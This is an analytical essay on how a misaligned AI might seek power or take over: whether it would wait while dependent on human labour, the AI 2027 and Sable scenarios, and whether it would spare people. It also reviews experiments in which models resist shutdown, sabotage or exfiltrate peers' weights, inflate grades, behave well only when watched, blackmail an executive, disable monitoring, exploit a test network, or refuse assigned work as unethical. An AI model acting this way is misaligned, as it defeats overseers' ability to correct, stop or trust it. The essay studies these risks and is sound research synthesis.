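The table leaves out the choice of doing neither. If people had a 90 per cent chance of finishing the lunar telescope, an AI that wanted only the telescope should prefer to leave them in charge, since each of the other choices gives it less than a 60 per cent chance. An AI that mainly wanted to keep running might earn money online and quietly pay its own server bills, so it would benefit if people continued to prosper. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic accounts of the danger rely heavily on the assumption that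 an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have little to gain by waiting. Without that assumption, the trade-offs are much more complex.

### Ruling people instead of replacing them

An AI that needed people alive might not need them to be free. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would need its own robots if it wanted a world without people, but could take control of the world without those robots if it was content to enslave people. Forethought expects AI systems to begin expanding industry by directing human workers, before robots take over the work.

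AI Impacts doubts that an AI could get cooperation from everyone it needed. But most of these people already work for wages for employers they have never met. An AI that controlled enough money, or had enough influence over a government, wouldn't need to convince a miner in Chile of anything except that the pay was worth the work. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour too. Stalin ruled the Soviet Union for decades, though he couldn't have grown its wheat or run its railways himself.

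The comparison has limits. A dictator's subjects can refuse to work, but an AI would be more exposed to a strike because, unlike a person, it needs electricity all the time. As long as a few large data centres held most of its chips, a fairly small number of power workers could stop it. If workers followed an AI's instructions through earpieces, as Cotra and Lee describe, they would need much less skill and be easier to replace, but the AI would still need someone at the power station.

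Dependence also gives an AI a reason to protect the people it needs, but not everyone. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, which is roughly 1 per cent of the world's population or less. An AI would also have reason to keep alive the farmers, doctors and teachers those workers need, and more people still if it wanted its industry to grow quickly. The number would shrink as robots took over more of the work.

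### Two stories about the period of dependence

Two well-known scenarios describe how an AI might get through this period. They show how the parts of the argument could fit together, but they are not evidence that events would go that way. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, a page of their book's online companion, that their scenario "isn't a prediction" and that any particular path becomes unlikely after even a few plausible choices. They stand by the ending because they believe most paths lead there.

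Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the other scenario, AI 2027, in 2025. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI called Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but decides against it because people could still likely "pull the plug". Instead it gives excellent advice, lobbies, trades favours and almost always follows the rules. Senior officials soon feel they can't work without it.

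AI 2027 describes a scenario in which the United States and China set up special economic zones for new factories in 2028, with AI as the central planner. Displaced workers come for the very high pay, and Agent-5, the American AI, tells them through phones and augmented-reality glasses how to build each part. Most of the new factories produce more manufacturing capacity, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. A Chinese AI with different goals could have been a dangerous rival, but the two AIs make a secret deal and persuade their governments to replace them both with a common successor. Because it has no rival, the successor can wait until 2030, when it has a vast robot economy and people have become an obstacle, and then it kills everyone.

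Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional AI, Sable, also knows it needs human infrastructure, but it can't make itself safe from rivals. In SuperSummary's account, it sabotages competing AI projects but can't reach some military laboratories, so it acts while it still depends on people. It causes a pandemic whose survivors rely on it for treatment, which lets it choose whom to save. The deaths leave jobs unfilled and end all resistance to automation, and robots replace more workers as more people die. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns to improve itself. It soon develops molecular factories and no longer needs human workers.

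Neither AI kills everyone while it still needs people, so both scenarios are consistent with AI Impacts' main point. To deal with the danger of waiting, Agent-5 lowers its hazard rate by earning trust and making a deal with its rival, while Sable faces rivals it can't reach and uses force to shorten its dependence on people. In the act-or-wait comparison, either could be a sensible choice for an AI in that position.

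Both stories also need generous assumptions. The million robots a month in AI 2027 is 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière thought plausible even two years later, though they assumed human engineers would run the factories, while AI 2027 relies on a superintelligence to manage the faster build-up. In Sable's story, people are remarkably slow to react. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds it seriously implausible that Sable's makers would do no real safety testing and that nobody would suspect an AI during years of plague. He adds that the obstacles Sable gets past are also chances to stop it. For example, researchers could take warning signs more seriously, and companies and laboratories could tighten their security.

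Agent-5's route looks easier because it requires less secrecy. People can see the factories and robots, and they want them. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow for something similar. AI might spread gradually through the economy, with people patching problems as they appear, until coordinated AI systems could cut people out if they tried.

### What the dependence gives people

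While an AI depends on people, they have time to find out its goals and correct it, but only if those goals are long-term and the AI understands what it needs and expects to do better by waiting than by acting at once.

People can influence that last condition, though not always in the direction they intend. In the example, closer monitoring that raised the hazard rate from 20 to 30 per cent would reduce the AI's best chance of lasting from 35 to 30 per cent, but it would also make the AI act now instead of waiting. This drawback doesn't apply to measures that make early action less likely to work, such as better security at laboratories and reliable ways to cut off a data centre's power.

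An AI would also find it hard to end this dependence in secret, at least with ordinary technology. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* points out that people would see conventional robot factories and could attack them before the AI had finished building. Cotra would watch for a fall in the number of people needed to sustain AI systems. Lee told Asterisk that he would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what they can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Nanofactories could make all these signs useless if an AI were able to invent them quickly and without large, visible experiments.

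Visible signs help only if people treat them as warnings. Companies already want to automate chip factories, so an AI could practise most of the skills on AI Impacts' list openly, as paid work. Governments also have reasons to hurry. In Luisa Rodriguez's account of her interview with Kokotajlo, whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence will gain unheard-of economic and military advantages. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes a paper arguing that people could lose their influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems, simply because machines become more competitive in almost every role.

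People could decide to keep an essential stage of AI production, such as running power plants, in human hands. AI would still depend on people for as long as they kept to that decision, but a country that did this might fall behind one that automated the stage.

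## Why the pursuit of security and resources could disregard human welfare

An AI that could run its own power plants and chip factories would no longer have a practical reason to keep workers alive, but that alone would not give it a reason to harm them. The argument that self-sufficiency would lead to catastrophe also depends on people being in the way of something the AI wants, and on the AI caring too little about them to change its plans.

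Yudkowsky (2008) made his remark about atoms in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it, he imagines an AI with molecular manufacturing that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, which would kill everyone unless the AI took living things into account. He later put the point in economic terms, arguing that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost because the AI gives up whatever else it could have made from the same atoms. This was in a list of claims that the economist Caplan (2016) answered one by one. Caplan agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice".

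Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls one form of this danger "infrastructure profusion". EA Forum's *Infrastructure profusion* defines this as turning large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, includes the premises that a superintelligence could take control of any resources on Earth and that intelligence does not determine an agent's final goals, but no premise that the superintelligence hates people.

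But the argument requires that the AI not care about humans, and Soares accepts in the discussion below his post *But why would the AI kill us* that he has not argued for that part.

### People as a threat

People can switch an AI off or build a rival to it. Holden Karnofsky points out in his blog Cold Takes that even a huge population of AI systems would be vulnerable if most of their servers were in a few places, because people could attack those places or shut them down.

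An AI could remove these dangers without killing anyone. *Instrumental convergence* describes an AI that takes away people's means of attack and permanently removes their ability to create competing AI systems. Karnofsky describes a milder possibility, in which AI systems build a headquarters with enough weapons and human allies that people hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

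The AI could also watch everyone. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than building surveillance that clever opponents could never evade. One commenter replies that several superintelligent police for every person would not use much energy compared with what the people themselves use.

Which of them is right depends on how powerful the AI is. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on Soares's essay that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A weaker AI might have worse options. It might carry out threats to make people back down, or find no way to be sure of its safety except killing them.

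People would therefore be in the most danger of being attacked as a threat when the AI was only just strong enough to defeat them. A little concern for them might not protect them much at that stage, because an AI that valued people's lives a billionth as much as its project would not give up a large gain in its own security to spare them.

### People as owners of land, energy and materials

An AI with nothing to fear from people might still want the land they live on and the energy they use. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. Cows are still numerous, he suggests, partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful than a cow. A sufficiently capable AI could turn the matter in people into something more useful to it.

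How much an AI would take depends on its goal. The lunar telescope needs a site, some factories and a supply of spare parts, and an AI could get these while leaving most of the Earth untouched.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that companies won't stop at AI systems with modest needs. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, it would consider the AI a failure and build another. Yudkowsky also describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the test network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. Yudkowsky infers that training an AI to solve harder problems also makes it more tenacious.

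The test is good evidence of tenacity, but weaker evidence of an unlimited appetite for resources, because o1 needed nothing more once it had the answer. Yudkowsky's argument for an unlimited appetite is more technical. If training leaves an AI with a hundred strange goals, it can probably always serve at least one of them slightly better with more energy. That goal alone would make the AI want all the Sun's output, unless another goal gave it a reason to hold back.

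### People as bystanders to industrial growth

An AI could also kill people without wanting anything they had. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt mentions boiling the oceans as a possible by-product of industrial expansion.

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a disc with Earth's radius intercepts about 174,000 terawatts. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of that and absorbs the remaining 120,000 terawatts or so, which is about 6,000 times what people use. Energy use would have to double about 12.6 times to equal the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

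To get rid of the extra heat, Earth would have to become warmer. The heat that an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if W is energy use in terawatts and the average surface temperature starts at 288 kelvin (15°C), the warming is roughly

288 × [(1 + W/120,000)^(1/4) − 1].

| Doublings of energy use | Energy use in terawatts | Approximate warming |
|---|---|---|
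| 0 | 20 | 0.01°C |
| 5 | 640 | 0.4°C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 3°C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 12°C |
| 12.6 | 120,000 | 54°C |

After 12.6 doublings the average temperature would be about 69°C, which would kill people and crops, though many computer chips could tolerate it. The formula leaves out the fact that warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the true temperatures would probably be higher and the oceans might eventually boil. Today's waste heat warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree, much less than greenhouse gases do.

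The world's energy use would match the sunlight Earth absorbs in less than 13 years if it doubled every year, or in about 38 years if it doubled every three. An AI industry that began with 1 per cent of the world's energy use would need between six and seven more doublings to reach the same level.

These figures assume that growth stays on Earth and that the extra energy doesn't come from sunlight already falling there. Fusion would meet the second condition, and *Instrumental convergence* describes hypothetical self-replicating factories on the sea floor that run on hydrogen from the water. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway, but they would take up land. If land receives an average of 180 watts of sunlight per square metre and the panels convert a fifth of that into electricity, covering every continent would supply about 5,400 terawatts,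 enough for roughly eight doublings, but people would lose their farmland well before then.

An AI could avoid the heat problem by moving its industry into space, and a very ambitious one would have good reason to go there eventually. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. But the AI would have to build its first rockets and factories on Earth, so the danger would depend on how much it built before it moved.

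In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin doubts that people would die passively while industry expanded around them. He expects them to fight back unless the AI had disempowered them all almost instantly. This is a good objection if people still have governments and armies, because they would notice the lost farmland and the rising temperature long before the twelfth doubling. They would then become a threat to the AI. But if the AI had secured itself first, people might see what was happening and be unable to stop it.

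### What it would cost to spare people

Yudkowsky wrote his essay on sunlight to answer the argument that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. This figure is correct, since it equals the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance, or (6.4 million)² / [4 × (150 billion)²] in metres.

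An AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to accept even a tiny loss for their sake. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the example of asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he doesn't hand out $77 for purposes that don't interest him.

This is a good answer to the argument from the size of the solar system, but an AI that cared even slightly about people might spare the few resources they need. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so with few resources. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If crops turned 1 per cent of sunlight into food, feeding everyone would take about 80 terawatts of sunlight, still less than a thousandth of what Earth absorbs.

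Greenblatt and Christiano think the biggest drawback for an AI of keeping Earth habitable would be delay. The AI would have to expand more slowly at first, and it might reach fewer distant resources as a result. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Greenblatt expects a delay of less than a month and a loss of well under a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually reach.

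Both estimates are for an AI that loses little by waiting. In the survival model, a month's delay at a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year lowers the chance of success by about one part in 1,200, hundreds of thousands of times more than a billionth. The same delay would lower it much less for an AI that had almost eliminated its risk of being stopped. An AI that secured itself before expanding would therefore have less reason to let people die for the sake of speed.

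Greenblatt describes other cases in which slight care would not be enough:

- The AI might be impatient, and value resources this year far above resources later.
- Several AI systems might be competing in an industrial race and be unable to agree to slow down.
- The AI might never get round to such a small priority, just as large human organisations rarely do small, cheap things unconnected with their main work.

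Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Expanding a few days faster would add almost nothing to the total resources AI systems could reach, but it could give one system a much larger share. Any system that slowed down for people's sake would therefore risk defeat.

### Would an AI care slightly?

Christiano argues that most people and societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things, including the environment, fictional characters and gods they don't believe in. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He expects an AI's preferences to form messily and sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could accept an estimate as low as 50 per cent for the chance that it would, but not 10 per cent.

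In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them, but says that making it care even that much is basically the same problem as making it care completely. Soares also believes this is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. However, he considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He fears that the AI would then prefer to make an improved imitation of humanity, which he would not count as survival.

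An AI might care about the wrong thing. If its training left it with a slight liking for human conversation, it could satisfy that liking with chatbots. If it was slightly unwilling to kill, it would have a reason to keep existing people alive. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that counts each killing as a loss of one unit and values its own use of a star at 1,000 units. It would count killing all eight billion people as equal to losing eight million stars, so it would accept a delay to avoid killing them, but it would have no reason to give them more than they needed to live. The commenter gives this outcome about a 1 per cent chance.

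Even an AI with the right kind of care for people might protect them without protecting their way of life. It could destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks might use only about a trillionth of its resources. Preserving Earth as well would take more, though he still expects less than a billionth.

An AI that didn't care about people might also spare them out of caution, for example because it might one day meet aliens who would pay to have humanity back. Christiano suggests that people who survived elsewhere could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might decide that sparing people was worth the few resources it would take. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would record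 people's brain states and sell them to aliens. All of these possibilities require other beings who care about humanity and an AI that takes their wishes seriously, so they would protect people much less reliably than an AI that cares about people itself.

Greenblatt estimates that there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that slight motivation would not be enough. Together these give about a 70 per cent chance that this motivation would protect people from industrial expansion. After including other causes of death, such as the takeover itself, he guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

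He calls the work "pretty low-effort notes" and the subject very speculative, so his numbers are best read as his judgement. The case that an AI might care slightly about people is strong enough to make extinction uncertain even after a takeover. But slight care would protect people less from an AI that kills to win a conflict, because the AI might then have much more than a billionth of its resources at stake. People who survived would still have lost control of their future.

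### Could people pay their way?

People might not have to rely on an AI's kindness if they had something to sell. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in which Freedonia needs six hours to make ten hot dogs and four hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes more buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they get the same food for 25 and 45 hours of work.

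An AI could gain from trade with people in the same way. It might answer customers' complaints better than any person, but if its chips could earn far more designing engines, it would gain by paying people to answer the complaints. Trade would also spare it the cost and danger of a war. These reasons to trade would be strongest while the AI still needed human labour to build its industry.

But the law doesn't determine how much people would earn. As long as robots were scarce, wages could stay high. Once an AI could build as many robots as it liked, it would pay a person no more than a robot would cost for the same work. Forethought estimates that a $100,000 robot does as much as six manual workers. If it lasted ten years, it would cost about $1,700 a year for each $40,000-a-year worker it replaced, before electricity and repairs.

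People could live on $1,700 a year only if food and housing were very cheap, but an AI that wanted more land and energy would bid up the price of both. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still pull carts after the car was invented, but their work wasn't always worth the price of their feed.

Trade might also be less profitable than theft. Suppose people on a piece of land do work worth $10 a day to the AI and need $8 a day to live. If the AI pays them just enough to live on, it makes $2 a day. If it could make $50 a day by using the land itself, it would do better to take the land unless doing so cost more than $48 a day in fighting, lost goodwill and other damage. Early on, the cost could easily be higher. It would fall as the AI grew stronger, while the value of the land to the AI might rise as its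 technology improved.

Yudkowsky uses the European settlement of the Americas as an example. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but he argues that this would not necessarily have made Europe richer, because their labour was not necessarily worth more than their land. The example is a fair warning about self-interest, though it also shows that trade and conquest can coexist for a long time.

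If there were many AI systems, they would need property rules to trade with each other. Taking people's land might worry systems that feared losing their own, and this could protect people. But the strongest systems could agree to respect only each other's property. *Instrumental convergence* makes a similar point about a coalition of superintelligences, whose members would not want to divide their resources again with newcomers.

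### When human labour adds nothing

Once AI production reached what Cotra calls supremacy, an AI would be worse off employing people, even unpaid. For example, a worker might save one robot a minute a day but need two minutes of another robot's time for supplies, supervision and correction. People could no longer earn wages from the AI or hold up its production by striking.

People who gave up their jobs to AI might still own land, mines and shares, and could live on the income, as many retired people do. But retired people can rely on courts and police to protect their property. If AI systems ran the courts, the police and the armies, people would keep their property only as long as those systems chose to respect it or another power made them do so. Before giving up their jobs, people would therefore need good evidence that the AI cared about them or would keep obeying the law when it no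 longer had to.

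## Experiments on whether current models act to avoid shutdown

The first of the four links in the argument is the easiest to test on current AI models. Nearly all the experiments use large language models as agents, meaning they can run commands and change files as well as write text.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the largest experiment, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to get the next one. Partway through, it learned that using the command again would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

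*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. A request in the user's message to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message put shutdown above every other instruction.

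Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a company deploying a model puts its standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message, a result Schlatter and colleagues call surprising. They report that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. That figure is far above Grok 4's 72 per cent, so it probably comes from runs with the instruction in the system prompt. The margin of error is about one percentage point, but a small change of wording could move the rate by 60 points or more.

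Models from different companies also behaved differently. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes earlier, smaller trials by Palisade Research, which ran the study. In those trials, o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow shutdown and in 7 of 100 when it was, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models complied almost every time. Palisade later ran a similar test on a robot and again found some resistance, which instructions reduced but did not eliminate.

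Thorstad gives four reasons not to treat these results as evidence that an AI would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. Nothing in the test could have harmed anybody, and it was a single study of a single task. When models were asked to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen. A clearer request could also end the resistance. The point about a single model is fair, but it applies only when models are asked to allow shutdown. Without that request, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about nine times in ten, and people may not always think to include it.

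His last reason comes from a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models. The team told three leading models how to shut themselves down, which was to keep asking for the next problem, and none resisted. The resistance also disappeared when the team explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. That explanation is unlikely to reassure a person afraid of dying, so much of the resistance seems to have come from uncertainty about whether the user wanted the models to shut down or to answer the remaining problems.

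Chin reports an apparently opposite result, in which Palisade saw more resistance when it told models they would never run again. Both results could be right if the permanence of a shutdown affects resistance only when the request is unclear. An experiment could test this by separately varying how clear the request is and whether the shutdown is permanent.

### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what they call peer-preservation, in which one AI system protects another from shutdown. In the cases they studied, resisting meant doing the assigned work badly, whereas a model that resisted in the maths test could still finish its work.

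The test takes place at a fictional company called OpenBrain. One model, the critic, has to grade another model's work or manage a server that holds the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the critic does its job properly, the other model will be shut down. The prompts never ask the critic to prevent the shutdown. The critic is given only a history of how well the two have worked together, in a company file, a stored memory or a line in its prompt. The history includes a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

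All eight models protected the other model in some runs. They gave it better grades than it deserved, interfered with the shutdown mechanism, moved its weights to another server, or followed the rules only when they believed people were watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 per cent of runs, and that Gemini 3 Pro moved a partner's weights in up to 97 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do the work, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeals process.

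These are the highest rates in particular scenarios, and the averages are lower. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* independently repeated part of the study, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and partner. (Its table of settings lists 50 runs for the original and 100 for the replication, but these numbers appear to be swapped, so the original probably used 100.) It confirmed that most models protected trusted partners more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original team also got different results from those it had published when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

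The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job if the critic gave a low score. Across four models, the critics protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI. Solidarity among machines is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a habit of sparing colleagues, human or AI, would fit the results better.

Having a partner also made some models protect themselves more. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown 31 per cent of the time on average when another model was present, but 1 per cent when it was alone. In a separate experiment with four models, described in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found that a partner raised self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Some of Yang's models overrode the shutdown, some refused on ethical grounds,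 and some complied fully.

### Agents with nothing to finish

Researchers from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford gave agents no task beyond exploring their surroundings, so a shutdown could not interrupt any work. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), agents sabotaged the shutdown of another agent in 38.3 per cent of runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4 per cent in control runs. If the control runs show how often agents would have interfered anyway, about a fifth of the sabotage was unrelated to protecting the other agent.

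Agents sabotaged the shutdown more often when it looked final and when more agents took part, and less often when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. An explicit ban reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it. Presenting shutdown as a routine procedure also reduced sabotage considerably in all the models. Giving agents a task unrelated to the shutdown almost eliminated sabotage, but the rate rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

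The agents often explained their actions in dramatic terms. Actualno's *ИИ иска право на самозащита* reports that agents wrote of a "right to self-defence" and that one described a shutdown as attempted murder, because the other system would lose data tied to its identity and memory. Some discussed how to avoid setting off warnings. The researchers stress that this does not mean the agents are conscious. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) names Hagendorff as the scientist behind the study. Its headline says that agents sabotaged their own shutdown, but the 38.3 per cent figure refers to the shutdown of a partner.

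The effect of an unrelated task is reassuring, since most agents in use have work to do. It also suggests that part of the sabotage came from agents having no specific task. An agent told to explore will look for something to respond to, and another agent's approaching shutdown may be the most striking thing it finds.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from June 2025, when Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated office where they could read the company's email and act on their own. In one scenario, a model with an ordinary business task learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. VentureBeat's *Anthropic study* reported that the highest rate of blackmail was 96 per cent.

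Chin points out that the researchers deliberately removed the less harmful options. The test could therefore show what a model does when it has to choose between blackmail and failure, but a model in a real office could usually write to somebody else or object. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less frequent but did not eliminate it. Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

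Newer Claude models do much better on this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers looked for the source of the behaviour and for ways to remove it. A blog summary of the work (ice-ice-bear, 2026) reports that the blackmail rate was 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and has been zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two possible causes of the misbehaviour. The later stages of training might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have come from the first stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and later training had failed to suppress it. The paper concludes that the second was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's training for good behaviour used ordinary chat conversations, in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for chatbots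 but did not carry over to agents. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of this training on a smaller model, misbehaviour in the test fell only slightly before levelling off.

Some changes to the training worked much better than others, according to the figures that CalcSnippets (2026) lists:

| Change to the training | Rate before | Rate after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first intervention | 22% | 15% | 32% |
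| The same, with answers rewritten to include reasoning about values and ethics | 22% | 3% | 86% |
| A large set of documents about Claude's principles | 65% | 19% | 71% |

The first two rows are rates of misalignment in general, and the last is a rate of blackmail. Chin adds that the training behind the last row included fictional stories about well-behaved AI. Comparing the first two rows is most useful, because it suggests that a model learns more from the reasons for a good action than from the action alone. If so, a company might improve a model's behaviour in situations nobody thought to include in its training.

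Even if a model never blackmails anyone in 100 runs, its true rate of blackmail could be as high as about 3 per cent. Anthropic's scenario has also been famous since 2025, so good behaviour in it may not carry over to less familiar cases. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in leading models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Chin sees the same underlying motive in these failures. But a model that helps with fraud isn't protecting itself, so the failures are better evidence that agents still misbehave than that they still try to survive.

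### How much the goal in the prompt mattered

Many of the tests told models in strong terms to pursue a goal. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published research suggesting that this wording accounted for most of the blackmail and other scheming found in earlier studies. Kahn reports that when prompts did not stress the goal's importance, scheming or sabotage by models to preserve themselves fell to almost nothing. The DeepMind researchers also said that companies almost never use such language in their prompts.

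Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, strongly instructed OpenAI's o1 model to pursue a goal that conflicted with its developers' plans. According to Chin, o1 tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent of runs, but in less than 1 per cent without the strong instructions.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of what drives such behaviour. It uses 400 scenarios in which an agent has a short, harmless task. The experimenters could add or remove four things: a long-term goal, a penalty for failing to advance it, hints about how to pursue it, and monitoring. Adding a long-term goal increased scheming the most and led all five agents tested to scheme at high rates. A penalty, such as the threat of replacement by a better system, often made agents write about scheming without doing it. Monitoring did not reliably reduce scheming,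 and several models schemed more under disclosed monitoring that covered their actions but not their reasoning.

We can infer little about ordinary use from the rates, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during a trial with both a long-term goal and a hint. Human reviewers also rated the short tasks only 2.7 out of 4 for solvability, so some agents may have struggled to do the harmless task. The comparison between runs with and without a long-term goal is more reliable, but the long-term goals included self-preservation. When self-preservation was the goal, the researchers supplied the wish to survive, so those results can't show whether a model would seek survival as a means to something else.

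Prompts that emphasise a goal can't explain every result. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not emphasise a goal. The Stuttgart and Oxford agents had no task for a prompt to emphasise.

### Four explanations

The experiments' implications for the wider argument depend on why the models acted as they did. None of the four main explanations requires a survival instinct, so LeCun and Zador's objection that machines have no instincts doesn't rule any of them out.

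Models may resist shutdown because they work out that they must keep running to finish their tasks, as the instrumental argument holds. If this is right, resistance should become more common as companies give capable models longer tasks. Another possibility is that training has rewarded models for finishing tasks, so they work around obstacles without reasoning about survival. Chin reports that Palisade's researchers suspect this second explanation, because training on maths and coding problems mainly rewards the correct final answer.

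Models might also imitate people, who plead for their lives and cover for their colleagues, or machines in science fiction, which rebel when somebody tries to switch them off. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic argues that models trained on such stories may repeat the pattern under pressure. Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test, and might then act as the scenario seems to call for or behave better than it would elsewhere.

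These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | If the model has no task to finish | If shutdown looks routine | If the model thinks the situation is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival as a means to the task | Almost no resistance | Little change, as the task is still lost | At least as much resistance |
| Training that rewards finishing | Almost no resistance | Little change | Little change |
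| Imitation of characters | Resistance if the situation resembles a familiar story | Less resistance | Little change |
| Playing a part in a test | Resistance if the set-up seems to invite it | Less resistance | Less resistance |

The Stuttgart and Oxford experiment is the best test of the first two explanations, and it is evidence that neither is complete. Its agents had no task to protect but often interfered. The peer-preservation study supports the same conclusion, since a model that inflates a partner's grade is failing at the task it was given. Confusion about the instructions doesn't explain the behaviour either. In the replication, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for ignoring them in 99 per cent of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, although another AI model classified the transcripts.

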